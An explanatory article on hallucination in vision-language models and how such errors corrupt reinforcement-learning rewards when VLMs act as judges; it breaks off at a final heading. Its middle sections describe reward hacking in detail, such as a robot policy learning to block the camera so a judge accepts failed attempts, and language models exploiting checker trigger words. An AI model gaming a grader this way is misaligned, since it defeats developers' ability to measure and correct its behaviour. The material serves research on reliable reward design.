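# Hallucination in vision-language models, and why factual errors matter more when their outputs serve as training feedback

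## What hallucination is in a vision-language model, and how its output becomes feedback

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text or a score. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and medical scans, and operate computers from screenshots. Developers also use them as graders. The VLM receives a recording of what another system did, and its output becomes the signal that trains that system. VLMs sometimes report things that their images do not show, which researchers call hallucination. The word now mostly refers to an error, but it once had a favourable sense in computer vision. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to methods for sharpening and filling in pictures, where the goal was to invent plausible detail.

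### From pixels to words

The introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a modern VLM into an image encoder, a language model and a connection between them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. It then averages neighbouring patch vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 "visual tokens" for the whole image, one for every block of 56 by 56 pixels. The encoder lets patches exchange information before the averaging, so a visual token holds more than an average of its block's pixels. Small details can still be lost at this stage, before the language model processes the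 image.

The connection is usually a small network that resizes these vectors to the width the language model uses. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, this network also combines each two-by-two group of features into one token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). The visual tokens are placed alongside the words of the question, and the language model processes them like any other token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this for an earlier Qwen model. The newer Qwen3.5 was trained on interleaved text, images and video but still has a separate vision encoder, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). The model receives video as a sample of frames, so it misses anything that happens entirely between two of them.

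Text comes out one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the language model computes

p(next token | image, question, tokens so far),

picks a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The image is one influence on the probability among several, and no step compares the finished sentence with the picture. After "a mug of coffee and a", the word "spoon" may be probable because the image contains a spoon, or because spoons follow mugs in a great deal of text. The output looks the same either way.

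### One picture, several false sentences

A camera in a robotics lab's kitchen might show a robot arm reaching towards an open drawer, and a counter with a blue mug, a kettle to the right of the mug, three apples and a jar labelled SALT.

| Kind of hallucination | False sentence | What the camera recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "A spoon lies beside the mug." | No spoon |
| Attribute | "The mug is red." | A blue mug |
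| Count | "There are four apples." | Three apples |
| Relation | "The mug is to the right of the kettle." | The mug is to its left |
| Misread text | "The jar contains sugar, according to its label." | The label reads SALT |
| Event, in video | "The arm closes the drawer." | The arm touches the handle and draws back; the drawer stays open |

Published schemes divide this list differently. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) classifies counts under objects and groups relations and events at the scene level. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), annotators had labels for invention, mischaracterisation, misread text and miscounting, plus a sparingly used "other". Object invention has been measured the longest, and CHAIR, a metric from 2018, counts only invented objects.

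Models can make errors about video that they cannot make about a still image. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) separates a wrong action, such as closing for opening, from a wrong order, where both events happened but the output reverses them. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by whether the video contains any evidence of the event. A report that the arm closed the drawer is a distortion if the arm opened it and a fabrication if the drawer never moved.

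All the sentences in the table contradict the recording. "The kettle is hot" does not, because a photograph can't show whether a kettle is hot. Ji and colleagues call output that contradicts its source intrinsic hallucination, and output that the source can neither support nor refute extrinsic hallucination, which they note is sometimes true. Mickus and colleagues count both as hallucination but exempt hedged wording such as "it looks like". Counting both suits a model that grades. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the drawer and the VLM reports that the drawer is shut, the report may be right, but the VLM has no evidence for it and may be wrong the next time the arm blocks the view.

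Errors about the image also differ from errors about the world. "Table salt is a compound of sodium and iodine" is false whatever the image shows. Chen and colleagues call errors about the image failures of faithfulness and errors about the world failures of factuality, though the distinction is not always clear. They list a model that mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids under factuality, but many people would say it had misread the image. A grader of robot videos mostly has to be right about the image, since it is judging what happened in front of the camera.

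Vision-language models also describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, visual questions without attaching an image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a "mirage" because the model invents the input itself, whereas a hallucination adds false details to a real input. The description lacks support in both cases, and a missing or failed upload produces no warning.

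### Why it happens

Sometimes the visual tokens carry too little information. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, how many cars were in a car park, and it answered 12. Their program then magnified regions that had received little of the model's attention and asked more specific questions about each crop separately. The corrected count was 21. The method did not change the model's weights, and it cut the hallucination rate across their benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points.

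VLMs also make errors when the image is clear. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, one ordinary and one with an edited count, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Sixteen VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. Of the wrong answers, 77% gave the usual number for that animal or object, whereas poor counting would have produced more scattered errors. Researchers call this tendency to answer with what usually goes together a language prior. The models gave the usual number in 64–67% of cases where the edit had removed something, against 22–36% where it had added something. This difference matters when a VLM is used as a grader, because an unfinished task often looks like a finished one with a piece missing.

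"Language" may be too narrow a name for this prior. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier test of the same kind in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. Five models scored 100% on familiar subjects and 17.05% on altered ones, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. Writing the subject's name into the altered image lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, which they took as confirmation that the bias comes from text. Alzahrani and colleagues instead removed the name from the question, writing "animal" for "parrot". Almost nothing changed, so they concluded that recognising the subject in the picture triggers the error. The two results are compatible, because removing the word makes little difference once a model has recognised the parrot, but adding a label can still strengthen the bias.

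The falsehood can also come from the question. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked models in two ways about an object that would fit the scene in a photograph but was absent from it. For a baseball scene with no cap, one question was whether the image contained a baseball cap. The other was "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" On one set of images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised objects that were present 94.0% of the time and denied the plausible absent ones 81.5% of the time, but it rejected the false premise in the second kind of question only 64.8% of the time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, the figures were 94.8%, 54.6% and 6.3%. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that perception is no longer the main problem. That holds for everyday objects in ordinary photographs and for the five fairly small models they tested, but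 the car park example shows that it does not hold everywhere. A prompt for a grader has to name the event it asks about, so careless wording, such as "How well did the arm close the drawer?", can also lead the model to accept a false premise.

Training can also reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. A guess sometimes earns marks and "I don't know" never does, so training and evaluation favour guessing. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for images in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Under the standard training loss, the best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. If most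 questions can be answered without the image, such as "What colour is the banana?", this quantity is close to zero and the two models have almost the same loss. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so they don't teach the model how to respond to one.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a remedy by training models on the same questions with the right image, a blank one and two wrong ones, with a refusal as the target for the last three. The rate of unsupported answers to blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. In their ablations, most of this drop came from the blank and wrong images. They also trained with a loss based directly on the information argument, only as a diagnostic, and the rate barely changed. So the gap in the data seems to be the stronger part of the explanation. However, one of the models trained with the remedy also refused 3.5–25% of valid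 images across four training runs.

### How the output trains another system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and score. For a robot that has to close the drawer, one round goes like this:

1. The policy, which is the model under training, receives the camera image and the instruction and assigns a probability to each movement it could make.
2. It makes an attempt, a sequence of movements drawn from those probabilities.
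3. Something assigns the attempt a number, the reward.
4. An update adjusts the policy so that movements from attempts with higher rewards become more probable.

Training repeats the round many thousands of times to raise the expected value of Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The formula includes the reward but not the state of the drawer, so researchers distinguish the proxy reward, the number used in training, from true success at the task.

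A reward for a real kitchen is hard to write by hand, because a program would need to know the position of every drawer and mug. A VLM needs only the picture and the instruction. The oldest way to get a number out of one skips text altogether. Models in the style of CLIP have one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors (embeddings). The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the instruction, F(l), and that of the current camera image, F(o):

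r = ⟨F(l), F(o)⟩ / (‖F(l)‖ ‖F(o)‖).

*Preference VLM* (2025) plots this reward over an expert's successful attempt and finds that it tracks progress only partly and is too coarse for fine manipulation.

A VLM that generates text can instead answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the arm has closed the drawer. The training program converts the answer into 1 or 0. A general-purpose model prompted in this way is called a judge. Yes-or-no verdicts are simple, but an untrained policy almost never succeeds, so it may receive only zeros and learn nothing.

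Progress scores fill that gap. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to rate the progress shown in a camera frame on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They labeled frames by time, counting later frames of a successful recording as further along. The trained model chose the exact step 13.87% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing among the eleven steps, and came within 0.2 of it about half the time. Robot policies trained on these scores in simulation still improved on their starting point, so a reward can be useful even when it is quite inaccurate.

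The VLM can also compare two frames. Wu and colleagues trained another version that outputs +1 if the later frame is closer to the goal than the earlier one and −1 if it is further away. *GoalLadder* (2025) describes how other researchers collect many such preferences and fit a separate reward model to them. Comparisons don't require a single scale that holds across every situation. In the experiments of *VLM-AR3L* (2026), relative rewards worked better on ambiguous or cyclic tasks, while absolute rewards did well where progress had a clear overall direction.

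The last form of feedback is the critique, a written account of what went right or wrong. A program or a second model has to turn it into a number before it can serve as a reward, unless the policy takes the text itself as input for its next attempt. Other forms of feedback can also include a short critique. For example, the comparison model of Wu and colleagues writes a brief physical comparison of the two frames before it gives its +1 or −1.

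### Errors in a reward

A false positive rewards behaviour that did not succeed, as when the drawer is still open and the VLM says it is closed. A false negative withholds the reward from behaviour that did succeed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, report both errors in a simulated task where a robot closes a tap. On frames where the arm's pose was far from an expert's, their VLM recognised 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It therefore answered "success" for 20% of the frames in each group, so its answers on those frames carried no information about whether the tap was closed. On frames where the arm was close to the expert's pose, it made no errors. This is only one task, but it shows that a grader's reliability can depend heavily on the arm's pose, which the policy controls.

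Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting such errors, without doing the task better. It requires no intention to deceive, because the update makes rewarded movements more probable whether or not the reward was deserved. In chat models, for example, human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the chat model then learns to sound sure.

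The word "hallucination" fits some of these errors better than others. A critique that wrongly describes the drawer sliding shut is a hallucination, and so is a false "yes". A progress score of 0.9 is a claim only by convention, and a cosine similarity of 0.3 between an image and the words "close the drawer" is neither true nor false. But *Rewarding DINO* (2026) warns that looking similar to the goal is not always the same as getting closer to it. An arm resting against the handle of an open drawer may resemble the instruction enough to score well. The policy then receives credit for closing the drawer, although no model has described it as closed. The term "false positive" covers both this error and the false "yes".

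## Why an error in a reward does more damage than the same error in an answer

When a vision-language model misreads a photograph, its false answer misleads whoever reads it. That can be serious, but nobody picked the photograph because the model would misread it, so the model's error rate on the next thousand photographs should be about the same. When the model is the judge that rewards a policy in training, its error rate can rise. The policy produces the recordings that the judge grades, and each update makes the kinds of attempt that earned rewards more common, including those rewarded because the judge misread them.

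### A judge that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a judge watches a robot trying to close a drawer. It accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. The robot's ordinary behaviour is to push the drawer, which works 30% of the time and earns an average reward of

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34.

The robot can also hold its arm between the camera and the open drawer. This never closes the drawer, but the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns an average reward of 0.60.

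Before training, the second behaviour makes up 1% of attempts. A developer who checks the judge on a sample of these attempts will measure its accuracy as 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.40, or 89.5%, and will probably see nothing wrong. Training then shifts the policy towards the behaviour that receives more reward.

| Share of attempts that block the camera | True success | Average reward | Judge's accuracy |
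|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7% | 0.34 | 89.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.47 | 65% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 40% |

The judge is the same model in every row. Its accuracy falls because the policy now mostly produces attempts that the judge scores wrongly, while the average reward keeps rising.

The shift can be fast. One idealised update rule multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Under this rule, the odds of the second behaviour grow by a factor of e^0.26, about 1.3, at each update. That behaviour makes up half of all attempts after 18 updates and 99% after 36. Real updates are noisier, and the policy may get better at pushing. Pushing would have to succeed more than 62.5% of the time to earn an average reward above 0.60, so the loophole has the greatest advantage while the policy is still bad at the task.

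### Rare successes and lone false positives

Even without a loophole, a fairly accurate judge can give most of its rewards to failures. If a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and only 2% of attempts succeed, then out of 1,000 attempts it rewards 18 of the 20 successes and 98 of the 980 failures. Only about 15.5% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. At a success rate of 30%, the figure would be 79%. When a policy rarely succeeds, false positives are therefore the errors to fix first. At the 2% success rate, lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of real successes to about 65%, whereas accepting every success would raise it only to 17%.

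Some training methods magnify these errors. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly the update reinforces or suppresses it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail and the judge wrongly accepts one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.331, so the accepted failure gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If the judge had rejected all eight, every advantage would be zero, so the group's whole learning signal comes from the false positive. With a false positive rate of 10% and independent errors, about 57% of all-failure groups contain at least one false positive.

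A false negative in the same position does less harm than a false positive. If the judge rejects all eight attempts when one succeeded, the policy fails to learn from the success but isn't trained toward a wrong behavior.

### When errors only slow learning

A lone false positive does little lasting harm if the next one rewards a different kind of failure, because the pushes tend to cancel out. Let s be the success rate of a behaviour, TPR the share of successes that the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures that it accepts. The expected reward is

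E[r] = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × s.

If TPR and FPR are the same for every behaviour, the expected reward is a straight line in the success rate s. As long as TPR is larger than FPR, behaviours that succeed more often earn more. For the drawer judge, the line is 0.10 + 0.80s. A difference of 20 percentage points in success becomes a difference of 0.16 in reward, so the policy needs more attempts to detect it, but the better behaviour still earns more. A behaviour that never succeeds earns 0.10 on this line. Blocking the camera earns 0.60 only because the judge's false positive rate is different for that behaviour.

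Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this means for GRPO. If p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, then on average it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)², with J = TPR − FPR,

where η is the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero the policy drifts. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python, flipped its rewards at chosen rates, and saw the change from learning to unlearning where the equation predicts it. The equation also gives no change at all when p is exactly 1, because training cannot reinforce a correct answer that the policy never produces. The same applies to a loophole that the policy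 never tries.

Experiments show that some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. Slower learning also means a worse final model if the developer stops training after a fixed number of steps. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

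### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

A systematic error is one that depends on what the policy does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared systematic and random errors. They trained two language models on sums of decimals, where a program can check every answer perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result.

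Then they made the checker accept any output that contained a chosen trigger word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of otherwise normal working, and its progress stalled. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, which was never run, and made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the clean checker. The damage depended on the habit that came with the word, which Egashira and colleagues measured as the average true advantage of outputs containing the trigger. When this value was negative, common triggers caused collapse and rare ones usually faded away.

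The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side, and learning stalled. When the checker accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because all its errors pushed the model in the same direction.

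False negatives did less harm, even when they were extreme. A checker that rejected every answer in English at first rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic, though late. But if a checker rejects every answer in a whole subject, the policy can't work around it and learns nothing in that subject.

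Using a perfect checker on one step in ten repaired most of the stalled runs, but preventing collapse, the worst case, took a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger and combined it with correct working.

Some systematic false positives do not become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak test suites for code, which accept some wrong programs without any planted error. The share of false positives did not grow during training, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The suites still separated right from wrong on average, and the policies did not learn to exploit the gaps for more reward than correct code earned. So a false positive becomes dangerous only if the policy can repeat it at will.

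Most of this evidence comes from text. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. But there is good reason to expect a vision-language judge to make systematic errors. In Liu and colleagues' tap-closing task, the judge's errors depended on the arm's pose, and language priors cause the same kind of error repeatedly. Unlike random errors, these can be exploited by a policy that learns to produce the pose or view that misleads the judge.

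### Optimising a reward model too far

When a reward model outputs a continuous score, the same problem can be plotted as a curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the large model's preference labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

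They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. With d as its square root, the gold reward after picking the best of n answers by proxy score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β is the rate at which that gain falls. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the total gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. More preference data raised the gold reward and reduced the damage from over-optimisation.

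Gao and colleagues also asked whether plain noise could explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, with the reward and the noise both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high noise. When the two have equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. But the true reward still rises with the proxy, however strong the selection. The observed fall must therefore come from a different kind of error, either noise with a different distribution or errors tied to particular outputs, which is the same distinction as in the drawer example.

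A developer can stop before the peak, but has to know where it is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related it to the number of human comparisons, M, behind the reward model. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Past about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. It also means that data helps slowly. If √log M is taken literally, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion.

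### Why random rewards sometimes help

A reward that ignores the answer accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (TPR equals FPR). Every behaviour then earns the same on average, and the policy should drift. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 when a coin toss decided each reward. It improved by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 24.1 when rewarded for matching a label known to be wrong. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the random or wrong-label rewards, or got worse.

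Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's existing habit of writing Python. It did this in 65% of its solutions, without being able to run the code, and those solutions were much more accurate than the rest. After training on faulty rewards, the share was about 90% or higher. They got part of the gain without training by starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the model's accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. They suggested that the wrong labels also helped because many were close to the right answer and because the model had to produce a readable answer to match one.

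Shao and colleagues suggested that training with coin-toss rewards can still favour Python because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argued that this favours what the model already tends to produce. When they removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

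Other researchers suspected the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that faulty rewards push these models towards retrieving stored answers.

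Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They argued that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

In the most informative test so far, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on exactly the same answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9, a difference that must come from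 the model being trained. Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. One run still climbed from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%.

These gains are real but unreliable, and the best runs are far above the average. They probably come from abilities the model already had, which almost any training can bring out. This fits the formula for expected reward, since a coin toss gives no behaviour a lasting advantage, whereas the drawer judge gives extra reward for blocking the camera. If a policy improves under a vision-language judge, the judge may have contributed little, so *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a faulty reward as a control.

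### Which errors a policy finds first

A judge can have many weaknesses that a particular policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a simple product predicted which one comes first:

exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts that show the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 patterns of worthless answer to mathematics problems, seven language-model judges and a small Qwen model as the policy. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often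 came first in only two.

Ordinary accuracy was an even worse predictor of exploitation. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's answers, and another had 93.3%. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run, because the more accurate judge was more likely to accept some of the worthless patterns.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, as the GRPO calculation would suggest. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and about two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted worthless answer therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

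When Lyu and colleagues made the checker reject the winning pattern, the policy exploited a different one, only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure also predicts only the first takeover. Once the winning pattern fills most of a group, its reward is close to the group's average, and another pattern that the policy still produces can replace it if the judge accepts that pattern even more often.

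Lyu and colleagues added examples of these patterns to the model's earlier training because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers matched any of them. Control runs without the examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. If the drawer robot blocked the camera in 1% of its attempts and 60% of those were accepted, it would receive about 1.5 undeserved rewards in a step of 256 attempts. That is slightly below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in the main runs, so the robot might get through a short training run without learning to block the camera.

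## Image captioners trained to match human captions (2018)

In 2018, image captioners were much smaller than today's VLMs and usually wrote one sentence of about nine words. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues counted how often those sentences mentioned objects that were not in the photograph. Some of the captioners had been further trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that compared their captions with human ones but did not use the photograph. Several of them hallucinated more after this training.

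### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach and colleagues called their metric CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions, one for objects and one for sentences:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Here are four invented captions, each for a different photograph:

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Absent from the photograph |
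|---|---|---|
| "A cat sits on a bed." | cat, bed | none |
| "A man holds a surfboard and an umbrella." | person, surfboard, umbrella | umbrella |
| "A dog sleeps on a chair beside a laptop." | dog, chair, laptop | chair, laptop |
| "A bus passes a bicycle." | bus, bicycle | none |

The captions mention ten objects, three of which are absent from the images, so CHAIRi is 3/10, or 30%. Two of the four captions contain an absent object, so CHAIRs is 2/4, or 50%. If the umbrella had appeared in the dog caption instead, CHAIRi would still be 30% but CHAIRs would be 25%.

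A program does the counting, so it needs a fixed list of objects. Rohrbach and colleagues used 80 types, such as person, dog, bench and dining table, that annotators had outlined in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs from Microsoft. The program converts plurals to singulars and uses a list of synonyms to match other words to the 80 types, so "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as one object so that the word "dog" isn't counted as an animal.

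An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if a human caption of the same photograph mentions it. The program needs both sources because each is incomplete. COCO has outlines for dining tables but not for coffee tables, and people call both of them tables, so with outlines alone a correct "table" could count as a hallucination. Human captions also leave things out. COCO has five for each photograph, and the writers were told not to describe unimportant details, according to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015). When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of the two sources, the measured rates went up because the program counted true mentions as errors.

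### A reward for resembling human captions

Developers mostly judged captioners by other scores, including CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation). Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed it to measure how closely a caption matches what most people write about an image. It splits each caption into phrases of n words, gives less weight to phrases that are common across the whole dataset, and compares the weighted lists:

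CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ g(c)·g(sⱼ) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖).

Here c is the machine's caption, s₁ to sₘ are the human captions, and g gives the list of weights for a caption. The final score is the average of the scores for phrases of one, two, three and four words.

Vedantam and colleagues expected that developers might optimise captioners for the score, which could produce captions that score well but read badly. They therefore proposed a variant, CIDEr-D, which limits credit for repeated phrases and penalises captions much longer or shorter than the human ones. Neither change helps against a fluent caption of normal length that mentions a bench that isn't in the image.

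The formula scores a caption only against the human captions, not the image. Mentioning a bench that isn't in the photograph therefore lowers the score by the same amount as mentioning a real bench that isn't in the human captions.

A captioner normally learns by predicting the next word of human captions. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a second stage that uses reinforcement learning to raise CIDEr-D directly. For each photograph, self-critical training works like this:

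1. The captioner samples a caption, picking each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. It writes another caption by taking the most probable word at every step.
3. A program computes the CIDEr-D score of both captions.
4. If the sampled caption scored higher, the update makes its words more probable. If it scored lower, the update makes them less probable.

The reward for the caption made by choosing the most probable word at each step serves as a baseline, as the group's average reward does in GRPO. The captioner in *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the average reward of several sampled captions instead.

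In tests by Rennie and colleagues, self-critical training raised one model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3 (multiplied by 100, as is usual). *Microsoft COCO Captions* reports a score of 85.4 for captions written by people, on a different set of photographs. The model may therefore have matched the human captions better than another person's caption would. Three other common scores also rose, but they too compare captions with human ones, so they add little evidence about accuracy.

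### The effect on hallucination

Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners with and without self-critical training on 5,000 photographs. Three of the captioners had attention, which lets a captioner weight some regions of the image more than others as it writes each word.

| Captioner | Attention | CIDEr | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | No | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
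| FC | No | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | Yes | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | Yes | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | Yes | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models. Hallucination rose most for TopDown, which mentioned absent objects in about 260 more captions out of 5,000. The share of its mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 6.1% to 8.8%, so it was not just naming more objects at the same error rate. FC hallucinated slightly less, and LRCN's rate did not change. These two had the highest hallucination rates to begin with, so they may have had more to gain from learning to match human captions, but five models are too few to tell.

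Rennie and colleagues had the opposite impression from looking at examples, in which self-critical training seemed to make attention models more accurate. A count over thousands of captions is better evidence, but the result depends on how the captioner selects words. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial captions (here five) at each step and extends the most probable ones. With this method, self-critical training increased Att2In's hallucination rate, to 12.2%. When Att2In instead took the most probable word at each step, self-critical training reduced the rate, to 10.8%.

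Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017), in *Speaking the Same Language*, used another kind of training, called adversarial training. They trained a captioner against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell machine captions from human ones. The discriminator receives the photograph along with the captions, and they also trained it to reject human captions that belonged to other photographs, which forced it to compare the text with the image. Rohrbach and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the photograph from 10.7% to 8.2%.

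CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3 at the same time, although people had judged the two sets of captions to be of similar quality. A developer who chose by CIDEr would have kept the captioner that hallucinated more. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that the discriminator can recognise a machine caption more easily when it mentions an object that isn't in the image, because people rarely do this. But the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the discriminator also favoured varied captions, so its comparison of captions with the image may not explain the whole drop in hallucination.

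### How a false caption can score higher

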